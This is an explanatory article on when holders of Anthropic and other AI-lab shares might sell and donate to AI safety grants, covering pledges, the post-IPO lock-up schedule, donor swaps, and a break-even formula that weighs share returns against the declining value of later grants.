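# When to Turn AI-Lab Shares into AI Safety Grants

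## Who holds lab shares and when they can become grants

Lab shares are stock, options or similar claims on a company that builds the most capable AI models. Founders, employees and early investors of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now hold fortunes in them, and many say they intend to give a large part away. Some want to fund safety grants, which pay for research, policy work, training people and other efforts to reduce serious risks from advanced AI. These donors have to decide when to sell. Selling early can pay for work that starts this year. Shares they keep may multiply in value and pay for more work later, but the price may also fall, and the money may come too late to be useful.

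The worry about giving too late comes from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Many people in the field expect it within years or decades, and they call their estimates of when it will arrive "timelines". Safety grants are mostly useful before it arrives, so a donor who expects it in 2030 has far less time to let shares grow than one who expects it in 2050.

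Shares in Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after a sale at $83 a share. At that price, an engineer there with 100,000 vested shares (hers outright, whether or not she stays in the job) would have $8.3 million. If she wanted half of it to go to safety work, she could keep all her shares until 2028 because she expects Anthropic to keep growing. She could also try to sell at once and fund a research group by Christmas, but a lock-up would prevent her from selling most of her shares until well into 2027. A lock-up is an agreement that bars existing shareholders from selling for a set time after a company goes public.

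### How much money is at stake

Anthropic sold 956 million new shares in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) puts the resulting value of the company at around $1.5 trillion and calls the sale the biggest in history. That value is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that options and similar claims will create. *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on the German investor site AktienCheck, counts about 13.2 billion shares after the listing, which at $83 each come to only $1.1 trillion. A group's reported percentage of Anthropic could refer to either total, so it is worth checking which one.

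Anthropic's seven founders each held between 241 and 245 million shares at the end of September 2026, according to the amended prospectus cited in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together they held about 1.7 billion shares, worth some $141 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80%, which an Associated Press story carried by KSL values at $112 billion. Because the pledge is a percentage, its value changes with the share price. In January, Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate of $3.7 billion per founder, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion.

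About half of Anthropic's employees also pledge shares to charity through a programme in which the company adds more, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays these ratios from the technology site TechCrunch, along with TechCrunch's estimates that the staff pledges are worth about $23 billion and the company's match about $53 billion at a share price near $95. Anthropic has reserved just over 550 million shares for its match, worth about $46 billion at $83 each. The $156 billion in the headline includes the staff pledges, the match and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a separate company fund with 5% of the shares, but not the founders'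 pledge.

For an individual, the match matters more than almost any likely change in the share price over a year. Suppose the engineer had pledged another 20,000 shares under the three-for-one terms. Her gift would be worth $1.7 million at the offer price, the company would add 60,000 shares, and the charities she chose would receive $6.6 million in total. Under the newer terms, the total would be $3.3 million. The match applies to gifts of equity, so the company may not add anything if an employee sells her shares first and gives the cash.

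People and organizations other than employees also hold large stakes. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include global health, animal welfare and AI safety. According to KSL, a spokesperson told the New York Times that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Neither the nonprofit's name nor the size of the stake is public. The largest charitable holding of lab shares belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. AI Coachella Valley (2026), a local business briefing and a weak source, puts its stake at about 26% of the company, or roughly $220 billion. That figure is consistent with the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March 2026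 funding round, but the valuation is based on what private investors paid, and nobody could sell a stake that large at that price.

AI safety is only one of the causes this money may go to. KSL's report gives as much space to global poverty and animal welfare as to AI, and it mentions that at least one Anthropic founder will soon give to the Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children. TechCrunch's interviews, as relayed by UA.News, suggest that much of the staff money will go to AI safety and to organisations linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to wherever they do the most good, but no one has published a breakdown by cause.

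### Which pledges are binding

Accounts conflict on whether the pledges are legally binding, partly because people use "pledge" for several arrangements. The simplest test is whether the donor has transferred the shares.

The founders' 80% pledge is a public promise about shares they still own, and people who have discussed it with Anthropic staff say, second-hand, that it is not legally binding. Press reports differ on what the founders promised: KSL says 80% of their equity, and Business Standard says 80% of their wealth. The reports mention no deadline, so a founder who grants nothing until 2040 would not have broken the pledge as reported. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The founders may be sincere, but a safety organisation cannot plan on the $112 billion, or on any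 part of it by a given year.

Staff pledges under the match are firmer, though how much firmer is less clear than many people assume. Donors cannot take back shares they have given to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which they later recommend grants. An unofficial estimate from the spring of 2026 put the portion of pledged equity that had moved to such funds at around 1%, with the rest only promised. Some people online have argued that the pledges must be binding because the equity already belongs to a donor-advised fund, but this holds only for shares already in one. UA.News notes that the final amount depends on whether employees fulfil their commitments.

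Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had set aside the 550 million shares to meet its obligations under pledges made before 30 September 2026, so it treats the match as something it owes once an employee delivers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, thezvi describes a Class E share that gives employees votes on special matters but no claim on profits, and that the company hands out almost entirely in proportion to the shares an employee has pledged. A pledge therefore gives an employee some say in how Anthropic runs. Whether an employee who changes her mind could keep her shares depends on her individual pledge agreement, which outsiders cannot read.

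These commitments vary in how binding they are. Shares inside a donor-advised fund can only go to charity. Staff pledges are as binding as each agreement makes them, and the company's match should follow when staff give what they pledged. The founders' much larger promise depends on their keeping their word. Even shares already in a donor-advised fund may not become grants for years, because US law sets no deadline for money to leave the fund. A donor can make an irrevocable gift in 2026 and recommend the first grant in 2036.

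### The steps between a share and a grant

A lab share must be released from lock-up before it can fund a researcher's salary. The holder can then sell it or give it away. If she gives it to a donor-advised fund, the fund sells it and holds the proceeds. She then recommends a grant, which the fund's sponsor pays after checking that the recipient qualifies.

The lock-up causes the longest fixed delay, from nothing to a full year depending on the holder. An ordinary sale of listed shares settles in about a day, but Anthropic has added its own step. Mint reports in *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* that after two early opportunities to sell, most employees may sell only through a 10b5-1 plan, a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between the plan and the first sale, but Anthropic makes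 many of its staff wait 60. They can set up a plan only in a five-day window around each set of quarterly results.

Companies usually impose this rule only on senior executives. Anthropic applies it more widely so that managers can talk openly with staff about confidential business without the risk of insider trading. Waiting becomes the default for donors, because an employee who misses a window has to keep her shares for another three months and then for the 60 days. She also cannot respond quickly to events. "You cannot immediately go and change your stock sales plan," Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser to Anthropic employees, said of someone who wakes up to a worrying headline.

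Gifts of shares may avoid some of these restrictions. An employee should ask the company whether a gift to a donor-advised fund needs a trading plan, and whether the fund, as the new owner, must keep to the same release dates. KSL reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until the spring, so a gift does not avoid the lock-up. Once the shares are free, giving them can still be better than selling them, because under US tax law a donor who gives long-held listed shares to a public charity generally avoids the capital gains tax due on a sale.

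The last step takes a few weeks for an established charity and longer for a new research group without charitable status. It is harder to predict how long the donor will take to choose recipients. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and does not follow automatically from having the money. Lab employees work long hours, and some observers expect many of them to put off the decision for years. Anthropic's rules do not cause this delay, and only the donor can shorten it, by choosing recipients before the shares become available.

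### The release schedule

Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, some on fixed days and some tied to the company's financial results. Financial Express published the full list of stages from an early version of the prospectus, when the company planned to sell 825 million shares. *Anthropic Aktie* gives calendar dates and later share counts for the stages up to May. The quantities in the table are the most that holders may sell.

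| Date | Who may sell | Shares, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Staff, former staff, and directors and officers who are not founders: 10% of their shares | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | Investors with less than 0.5% of the company | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Investors with less than 0.5% | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Investors with less than 0.5% | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Investors with less than 0.5% | 353 million |
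| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | Staff: a further 35%; some other holders | 1.7 billion |
| Second full trading day after the first-quarter results, or 17 May 2027 if earlier | Remaining staff shares; up to 29% of the founders' shares; some other holders | 3.0 billion |
| Second full trading day after the third-quarter results, or 18 November 2027 if earlier | Remaining founders' shares; remaining large holders | 1.9 billion |

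Smaller batches of roughly 450 to 560 million shares unlock between the results dates. They probably belong to investors who own more than 0.5% of the company, whose shares are restricted for up to 365 days, with some released earlier.

Reports disagree on whether the December to February releases include staff. Financial Express describes the first 76 days as a single window for employees, former employees and certain other holders. Gulf News ties the December date to small investors, and Mint lists only two openings for staff, 10% on the first day and 35% after the first results. The share counts favour the reading that excludes staff. If 315 million shares are 10% of what staff and former staff hold, they hold about 3.15 billion in total, and 35% of that is 1.1 billion, which fits within the 1.7 billion released after the annual results. This reading also leaves 55% for the spring, consistent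 with KSL's statement that many employees cannot access most of their shares before then. An employee's own signed agreement is still a more reliable guide than these reports.

On this reading, the engineer could have sold 10,000 shares on the first day, for $830,000 at the offer price. Another 35,000 become available early in 2027; Michael Kramer, a market strategist, guesses that the annual results will come in January. These 45,000 shares, worth $3.7 million, would pay for most of the giving she has in mind. The other 55,000 are released by 17 May. If she sets up a trading plan when the first-quarter results appear in, say, early May, and has to wait 60 days, her first sale would be in early July. A donor-advised fund could get the money to a grantee by August. It is worth asking the company now whether she may file her plan in an earlier window, so that the waiting period ends before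 the shares are released, because that could save her two months.

In an unofficial forecast from spring 2026, large-scale giving by Anthropic staff begins three to nine months after a listing. Counted from 19 November, that window is February to August 2027, which fits Anthropic's published schedule well.

### What holders could sell before the listing

Before November 2026, staff could turn shares into cash only when the company let them, usually through a tender offer, a sale in which staff of a private company may sell a limited number of shares. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes an early one, in which Anthropic bought back shares at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Current and former employees with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each. The sale totalled several hundred million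 dollars.

A much larger tender offer followed early in 2026. The fullest description is unofficial and rests partly on private information, so the figures are approximate. Staff sold about $5 billion of shares, with each person limited to $10 million before tax. A total cap of $250 million applied to sales from their donor-advised funds. The writer could not tell whether Anthropic or the fund's provider had set this cap, and believed that staff would otherwise have sold more.

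Shares in donor-advised funds could only go to charity, but the funds' sales came to a twentieth of what employees sold for themselves. The cap on those sales kept what staff could grant from the funds in 2026 low, however urgent they thought the work was. It also happened to make the funds richer, because investors paid $25.91 a share in the funding round of early 2026 and $83 at the listing. The same rule would have hurt the funds just as much if the price had dropped.

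OpenAI's staff have had even less freedom to donate shares. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reports that the company let them donate in 2021 and 2022, but not again until November 2025, about 18 months later than they had expected. Employees then had only a short time to decide how much to give, though the company told them to consult tax or financial advisers first. OpenAI had not filed for a listing by June 2026, and while a company stays private, its staff depend on donation windows like this one.

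### Who is waiting by choice

Since 19 November 2026, the lock-up has not been the only reason staff hold shares. Those who sold nothing on the first day are still holding the tenth of their shares that they were free to sell, either by choice or because they have not decided. The shares opened at $111.50 that day, and finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026) records the first close below $83 on 24 November, a fall of more than a quarter within a week.

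The founders are waiting mostly because a lock-up prevents them from selling. They can sell up to 29% of their shares, worth about $40 billion at the offer price, from mid-May at the latest, and most of the rest only in November 2027. They sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to KRCU, for close to $2 billion in total, of which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received about $280 million. The lock-up does not apply to that cash, so it would not explain any delay in granting it. But the cash is only about 1.4% of what they own, so they cannot sell most of the shares they have pledged before the middle of 2027.

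Early investors' sale dates depend on whether they hold more or less than 0.5% of the fully diluted company, which is about $7.5 billion at the offer price. Smaller holders can begin to sell on 15 December, while larger ones may have to wait up to a year to sell part of their stake. The Moskovitz and Tuna stake could fall in either group because its size is undisclosed. Its move to a nonprofit determined who benefits from it but not when it will be sold. The OpenAI Foundation differs from these investors because its shares have no public market and are tied to its control of the company.

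### Loans and donor swaps

The engineer probably can't fund a grant this winter with a loan secured on her 55,000 locked shares and repay it from sales in July. Lock-up agreements commonly ban such loans, because a lender who takes shares as security may end up selling them. Before the listing, according to the same unofficial account, the contracts of staff and investors banned both selling the shares and borrowing against them. She can probably borrow only against shares that are already free, which she could sell instead.

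A loan against free shares suits a donor who wants to give now and keep the shares. Suppose that after the annual results she borrows $1.5 million against her 45,000 free shares, worth $3.7 million, so the debt equals 40% of the security. If the share price then falls by 40%, the debt rises to 67% of the security, and the lender will probably ask for more or sell her shares at the low price. She gains only if the shares grow faster than the interest. The loan adds to her existing bet on Anthropic, and people whose salary, savings and future giving all depend on one company have little reason to increase that bet.

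A donor swap doesn't require a bank. Someone with cash makes grants now that the holder of locked shares chooses, and the holder later makes grants that the other donor chooses. Suppose a retired businessman plans to give $500,000 to global health this winter. He instead gives it to safety groups chosen by an engineer with locked shares, and in July she sends $500,000 to his health charities. Safety work gets its money half a year sooner, and global health gets its money half a year later. The swap helps only because the two donors support different causes. If he already planned to fund AI safety, the field would get the same amount on the same day, and only the choice of recipients would change.

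The two donors also have to agree on what she owes. If she owes $500,000, she bears all the risk of the share price falling and has in effect taken an interest-free loan. If she owes 6,000 shares, he has taken on a stake in Anthropic that he may not want. Such deals normally rely on trust rather than an enforceable contract. The account that raised the idea for Anthropic staff warned that trades between donors who only partly share each other's aims tend to go wrong. Swaps can work between friends for sums of this size, but swapping billions would require a donor who has billions in cash and is willing to rely on promises.

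Something close to a swap is already happening without any agreement. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, citing its expectation of "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the organisation might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster in response to these trends. A funder that spends cash now because it expects others to give later does for a whole field what the businessman does for the engineer. If Coefficient Giving does the same in AI safety, a donor who has to wait until July already loses less to the lock-up than the length of the delay would suggest.

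## The break-even test for holding shares another year

Early in 2027, after Anthropic's annual results, the engineer will have 45,000 free shares. She can turn the ones she means to give to AI safety into grants at once, keep them and give later, or sell them and hold something else, such as an index fund, until she gives.

### Selling and giving are separate decisions

Selling shares and making grants are separate decisions, though many holders combine them by planning to keep their shares "until it is time to give". The sale depends on what a holder thinks Anthropic is worth, and the grant depends on what safety groups can do with money this year. If she thinks the price is too high but knows no group she trusts, she should sell and wait to give. If she expects the price to double but knows a good research team about to run out of money, she may still do better to give now. The half of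 her shares she is keeping for herself would gain from the rise anyway.

A donor can also stay invested in AI without keeping Anthropic shares. One commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated in 2025 that Nvidia shares, bought partly with money borrowed at 5.5% interest, had returned about 120% a year since January 2021. The commenter admitted to picking a flattering example, and anyone who borrows half the purchase price loses their whole investment if the shares halve.

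If she gives the shares to a donor-advised fund, the fund can sell them without paying capital gains tax and buy something else. Fortune (2026) predicts that most newly rich AI donors will choose such a fund, partly because it lets them take the tax deduction and "punt the decision on where to give until later". For the purpose of timing, the money counts as given only when the fund grants it to a charity.

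A donor swap can also let one person give while another holds the shares. Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* describes an employee who wants to give $100,000 to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, before she can sell her shares. An outside donor would give MATS the cash immediately and take over her financial interest in the shares. Manifund, a charity that runs a funding platform, noted in April 2025 that Anthropic was not very interested. Outside donors now have much less reason to swap, because anyone can buy Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq.

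### Deriving the break-even return

Take one dollar's worth of shares, and call the good it would do as a grant today 1. If she holds it for a year, she will have 1 + R dollars, where R is the return (0.3 for a 30% gain, −0.3 for a 30% loss). Let V be the good that a dollar does next year compared with a dollar now. Waiting then does (1 + R) × V. She knows neither number in advance, so she has to use the expected value, E, which is the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Holding wins if

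E[(1 + R) × V] > 1

There are two main reasons to expect V to be below 1. One is too-late risk, h, the chance that events during the year make later money useless for her purpose. She might want to fund work on controlling AI systems, for example, and transformative AI might arrive before she does. The other is that a grant may buy less next year even if nothing so dramatic happens, perhaps because other donors have already funded the best projects. Call that yearly fall d. If r is the expected return, and if returns have nothing to do with the value of grants, holding wins when

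(1 + r)(1 − h)(1 − d) > 1

The break-even return is the r at which the two sides are equal, which is 1 ÷ [(1 − h)(1 − d)] − 1.

Suppose h is 15% and d is 20%. A dollar that earns nothing then does 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 times as much good next year as it would today. To match the good $1 does today, she would need 1 ÷ 0.68, or about $1.47, next year, which is a return of about 47%. Adding 15% and 20% would give 35%, which is too low. If the shares cost $83 when she decides, their expected price a year later has to be above $122 for holding to be worthwhile, which is higher than the $111.50 at which they opened on their first day.

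| Too-late risk (h) | Break-even return if d = 0 | If d = 20% | If d = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 32% | 75% |
| 15% | 18% | 47% | 96% |
| 30% | 43% | 79% | 138% |

These are average returns. Shares with a one-in-four chance of reaching 3.9 times their price and a three-in-four chance of losing a third of it have an expected return of about 47%, so they would break even on the test even though she would lose money three times out of four.

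Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, published a similar calculation in *Investing to Give* for a donor called Mary, who can give today or invest in stock-market index funds for ten years. The calculation multiplies three factors: the financial return, the change in the cost-effectiveness of the best grants, and "persistence", meaning how confident Mary can be that the money will still go to high-impact work after ten years. Persistence is separate from h, because by 2028 the engineer may have lost interest in giving or spent the money on something else, even if the world still needs it. If she thinks there is a 5% chance of that each year, the break-even return in the worked case rises from 47% to 55%.

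### When high returns and weak grants come together

The simple formula assumes that the share price and the value of next year's grants are unrelated. That is unlikely, because anything that makes Anthropic's price soar probably also changes what safety money can do. The full expression has an extra term:

E[(1 + R) × V] = (1 + E[R]) × E[V] + Cov(R, V)

The covariance, Cov(R, V), is negative if high returns tend to come in the same futures as weak grants. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely. In the boom, a dollar of shares becomes $2.34, but many other donors are also richer, and each dollar granted does only 0.48 as much good as a dollar today. In the slump, her dollar shrinks to 60 cents, and each dollar granted does 0.88 as much good. The average return is 47% and the average V is 0.68, the same as in the worked case, where holding just broke even. But here a dollar held does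 1.12 times as much good as a dollar granted today in the boom and 0.53 times as much in the slump. The average is 0.83, so holding does less good than granting now. With the same covariance, she would need an expected return of about 73% to break even.

If the covariance is negative, her money does the least good when she has the most of it. The covariance could also be positive. If AI companies boom because their systems can do research, safety groups may be able to buy that research, which would make her money most useful when she has the most. Either way, the covariance matters when she chooses between keeping Anthropic shares and selling them to hold something else. If it is negative, an asset with the same expected return that does well when Anthropic does badly is worth more to her as a donor.

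### Why the answer is usually to give part

The value of a dollar also depends on how much funding the field gets. Most fields have diminishing returns, so each extra dollar in a year does less good than the one before. The parameter η (eta) measures how fast this happens. If a field receives G dollars in a year, the good done by one more dollar is proportional to G to the power −η. When η is 0, each extra dollar does as much good as the one before. Doubling the field's funding cuts the value of another dollar by 29% when η is 0.5, and by half when η is 1. The 20% fall in the worked case corresponds to η = 1 and funding that grows by 25% in a year.

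*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Jeff Kaufman, 2025) gives an example in which the same $100,000 gift would raise funding by 9% this year but only 1% next year, once Anthropic staff start giving, so funding grows about ninefold. To do the same good next year, Kaufman would need nine times as much money at η = 1 and three times as much at η = 0.5. He allowed that Anthropic might fail, that a listing might take a long time, or that its staff might want to fund other things. Now that Anthropic has listed, the main remaining risk to his forecast is that its staff will fund other things.

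The test applies to the last dollar a donor gives, and a large donor's own gifts change the result. Suppose a founder has $400 million ready for AI safety, other donors will grant $1 billion this year and $1 billion next year, and η is 1. The shares have an expected return of 30%, too-late risk is 15%, and grants lose value only through crowding.

If he gives nothing now, next year's total will be $1.52 billion, and an extra dollar given today would do more good than the same dollar held. If he gives everything now, this year's total will be $1.4 billion and next year's only $1 billion, so he would do better to hold some back. An extra dollar does equal good given or held when he gives about $173 million now and holds $227 million. If other donors will grant $1.5 billion next year instead of $1 billion, he should give about $380 million now and hold almost nothing.

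The engineer's $4 million hardly changes a billion-dollar field, so the formula's result is almost the same for her first dollar and her last. But she funds particular groups, and one with a $2 million budget gains much more from her first $500,000 than from her third $500,000. Her best few grants may therefore pass the test while the rest of her money does better in shares.

### The case for selling and giving now

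The best-known argument for acting early is "Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now rather than later", a September 2025 LessWrong post by Daniel Eth and Ethan Perez. They recommend that people who plan to donate lab shares to reduce AI risk sell and donate most of them now, even if they expect the shares to grow much faster than the market. They admit that the post is one-sided.

Much of their argument is about d. They put the wealth of people who care about AI safety at tens of billions of dollars and their yearly spending at hundreds of millions, with much more to come within one or two years as lab staff became able to sell shares. Other rich people and governments may also start funding safety work as AI becomes more powerful. They say good projects currently lack money. They estimate that safety advocates spend only about $10 million a year on influencing US policy, while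 figures in the AI industry had announced plans to spend more than $100 million against regulation. Those opponents also hold AI shares, so a boom that enriched the engineer would enrich them too and raise the price of political influence.

They also argue that early grants make later money more useful. A group that hires this year can train people next year, and policy advocates need time to build relationships before a law is possible. Their example is the US Civil Rights Act of 1957, a limited law that set precedents for the much stronger acts of 1964 and 1965. This is their best argument for urgency, because it holds even if the engineer is right about Anthropic's growth.

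Eth and Perez's last reasons concern the shares themselves. They think safety donors as a group have too much of their money in Anthropic, and that anyone who keeps most of her wealth in one company takes a large personal risk. They also expect a negative covariance, because if lab shares do extremely well, transformative AI is probably close and donors will wish they had spent sooner. They preferred listed companies such as Nvidia and Google because donors could sell those shares at any time. Since November, donors have also been able to sell Anthropic shares outside the lock-up, so this reason now applies mainly to staff of private companies such as OpenAI.

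Some commenters doubted that donations would increase so much. One argued that existing funders could already spend ten times as much, but that risk aversion and slow grantmaking were holding them back. Another had expected a surge of donors after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk that never seemed to come. If they are right, d is smaller than Eth and Perez suppose, which favours holding. But a donor willing to decide quickly would then also find good grants that the big funders have missed. Anthropic's listing has since made a lot of money easier to give, but donors have no more time to choose recipients.

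Another objection came from a commenter who thought people with a lot of lab equity were probably wrong about which AI projects help, and half hoped they would wait. V depends on which grants a donor would make, so the engineer should estimate it for the groups she would fund herself.

### The value of waiting to learn

The objection that matters most for the formula came from a commenter who expects to know more next year about where to give. A year earlier, the commenter had put money into a donor-advised fund. In the United States, such funds can give only to tax-exempt 501(c)(3) charities, which can do only limited lobbying. The commenter now regretted the decision, having come to think that the best opportunities were outside those charities. Eth and Perez warn against the funds for the same reason.

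In the commenter's example, which uses made-up numbers, a dollar for your favourite cause today is worth as much to you as $1.70 for that cause in a year. You should then hold only if you expect a return above 70%. But you can give the money you keep to any cause, and you may have changed your mind by then. If $1.40 that you can give to any cause is worth as much to you as $1.70 that must go to today's favourite, the break-even return drops to 40%.

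Dividing 1.70 by 1.40 gives about 1.21, so keeping the choice open adds about 21% to the value of each dollar. A donor would get roughly that if she had a one-in-five chance of finding a cause twice as good within the year. The formula then needs one more factor, 1 + w, where w is the value of learning:

(1 + r)(1 − h)(1 − d)(1 + w) > 1

With the commenter's numbers, the break-even return in the worked case falls from 47% to about 21%. Most arguments about the share price would change it less, but this drop depends on a guess about how likely she is to change her mind.

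The commenter did not think that learning outweighed the reasons to give now, and others on the thread thought it mattered much less. Several pointed out that giving is a way to learn. If the commenter had tried to choose grants a year earlier, they might have seen the limits of a donor-advised fund sooner, and other donors learn from each grant too. Another reply was that the same argument applies every year, so on its own it would justify waiting until it is too late. The engineer can count w only if she will spend the year finding out. If she works 70 hours a week and reads nothing about grants, w is close to zero. She could list the facts that would change her mind, give some money now to groups that can find them out, and keep the rest uncommitted.

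### The case for holding through an intelligence explosion

The strongest support for holding comes from *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode about research in progress from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In it, Forethought researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the idea that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, when AI systems speed up AI research and progress becomes very fast. They think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly expect returns of 10 to 100 times.

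MacAskill and Davidson expect a large r. A tenfold return over four years is about 78% a year, well above the 47% in the worked case. They also do not treat the arrival of human-level AI as a deadline, which lowers h, and they expect that AI workers could remove the hiring bottleneck that slows charities' growth. A dollar might buy more in a few years than now, making d negative. If grants became 25% more effective each year and h stayed at 15%, holding would still be better even if the donor expected to lose 5% on the shares. They also say that the case for holding is much weaker for small donors, and MacAskill worries that giving well at scale may need years of real-world practice that AI cannot speed up.

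*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) argues that large donors should give 30% to 50% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and reports that a draft by MacAskill had them giving about 5%. Carol N assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to her share of all philanthropic funding, which is close to assuming η = 1. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of that year's funding. Other donors are waiting to give $100 billion a year, also in AI shares. If she waits until her $1 billion has become $10 billion, their $100 billion a year will have become $1 trillion, and she will provide about 1%.

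The tenfold return makes no difference in this example, because everyone else's money has grown just as fast. Her share falls because so many other donors have arrived, so the result depends on the $100 billion a year. That figure looks too high for AI safety alone. It is nearly the value of the Anthropic founders' entire pledge, spent every year, and they may spend much of the pledge on other causes. Even with smaller numbers, though, returns on lab shares help a donor less if the field's other donors hold the same shares.

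Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, objected more fiercely in a passage quoted under Carol N's post. He thinks that by the time of an intelligence explosion, either humanity will already have lost or funding will be abundant, so late money will do little either way, though he allows for some hedging across possible futures. Carol N replied that Mowshowitz and MacAskill care about different outcomes. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so he puts more weight on steering towards the best of them than on preventing extinction. That work might still be possible, or even easier, during the explosion. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe should use a much higher h than MacAskill does. Safety grants are mostly meant to prevent catastrophes, so the engineer probably should too.

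### What the test leaves out

The formula covers only one year, so repeating the test each year can give the wrong answer. Grants may do less good in 2028, while new money crowds the field, and more in 2030, once the field has grown. Holding the shares for one more year could then fail the test even though holding them for three would be right. Anyone who expects most of the good to come at one particular moment, as MacAskill does, needs to plan over several years.

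Donors can also easily undercount what giving now does. The 1 on the right-hand side should include everything today's grant leads to, such as the people it trains and the later grants they make possible. If those effects add 20% to the good done by a dollar today, the break-even return in the worked case rises from 47% to 76%. Eth and Perez compare early grants to an investment with compounding growth, but a donor can't get the money back and reinvest it, so grants and shares are not interchangeable.

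The test also leaves out the engineer's own position. It values a 50% chance of doubling her gift and a 50% chance of losing it the same as keeping it, which suits a small donor in a large field better than it suits someone whose salary and savings also depend on Anthropic. Her job and shares may also bias her estimates, because they give her a reason to hope for a boom and play down the risks, which would push her towards a high r and a low h. She could ask someone with no stake in AI companies to estimate both numbers before she decides.

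## How far the share price may rise or fall

The break-even test depends on r, the yearly return a donor expects from the shares she keeps. Most holders look first at Anthropic's record, because its shares have so far returned much more than any of the break-even rates in the last section.

### The price since 2021

Anthropic split its shares ten for one on 17 September 2026, so the table divides pre-split prices by ten. Private companies label their funding rounds by letter. The last column shows what shares worth $1 in each round would be worth at the $83 offer price.

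| Date | Who set the price | Price per share | Company value | Worth at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Series A investors | about $0.26 | $623 million | about $320 |
| May 2023 | Series C investors | $1.12 | $4.55 billion | $74 |
| March 2024 | Series D investors | $3.00 | $18.4 billion | $28 |
| March 2025 | Series E investors | $5.61 | $61.5 billion | $14.80 |
| September 2025 | Series F investors | $14.10 | $183 billion | $5.90 |
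| February 2026 | Series G investors | $25.91 | $380 billion | $3.20 |
| May 2026 | Series H investors | $58.90 | $965 billion | $1.40 |
| 30 September 2026 | Anthropic's board | $71.43 | about $1.2 trillion | $1.16 |
| 18 November 2026 | Buyers in the IPO | $83.00 | about $1.5 trillion | $1.00 |

The prices from 2023 to May 2026 come from *Anthropic stock*, a page run by Forge, a marketplace for private shares. Those from March 2025 onwards match the list in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. The 2021 price is the least certain. Reports put it at about $0.26, but *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), from the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev, gives only the valuation of that round, which was led by Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing AI safety donor. Dividing the $623 million valuation by $0.26 gives 2.4 billion shares, which is plausible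 for a company that kept issuing stock and had 4.1 billion shares in 2023.

The prospectus supports the most recent prices. Anthropic left the offer price blank when it first filed, but Protos found a footnote showing that the company had recorded a $2 billion expense for about 28 million shares to match staff donations, or roughly $71 each. After June, Anthropic also granted staff 91 million stock units that it valued at $5.8 billion, or about $64 each. Both figures fall between the May price and the offer price, as expected if the value was rising. The $71 includes a discount because holders could not yet sell freely.

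Holders gain from a rise in the share price, which can be much smaller than the rise in the company's value. Between March 2025 and the listing, Anthropic's value grew about 24-fold but its share price grew just under 15-fold, because the fully diluted share count rose from about 11 billion to 18 billion. A holder's gain will therefore be smaller than a forecast of Anthropic's value implies, unless the forecast allows for new shares.

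Suppose a donor sold $100,000 of shares at $5.61 in March 2025, when Anthropic was buying back stock from staff, and gave the money to a safety group. Those shares would have been worth $1.48 million at the offer price and $2.18 million at the record price of $122.18 on 3 December 2026. The grant was the better choice only if each dollar did at least 15 times as much good in early 2025 as it would have done at the listing. A grant that kept a good team together might have done that, but few grants could.

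To match the 47% break-even return in the worked case, the shares had to gain 93% over those 20 months, and they gained about 1,380%. Eth and Perez published their advice to sell in September 2025, when investors paid $14.10 a share. A reader who sold at that price missed a nearly sixfold gain by the time of the listing.

### What hindsight leaves out

People do this calculation for Anthropic because it succeeded, but not for Inflection AI, which raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and lost most of its staff to Microsoft the following year. A donor deciding in early 2025 whether to sell didn't know if her shares would turn out like Anthropic's or Inflection's.

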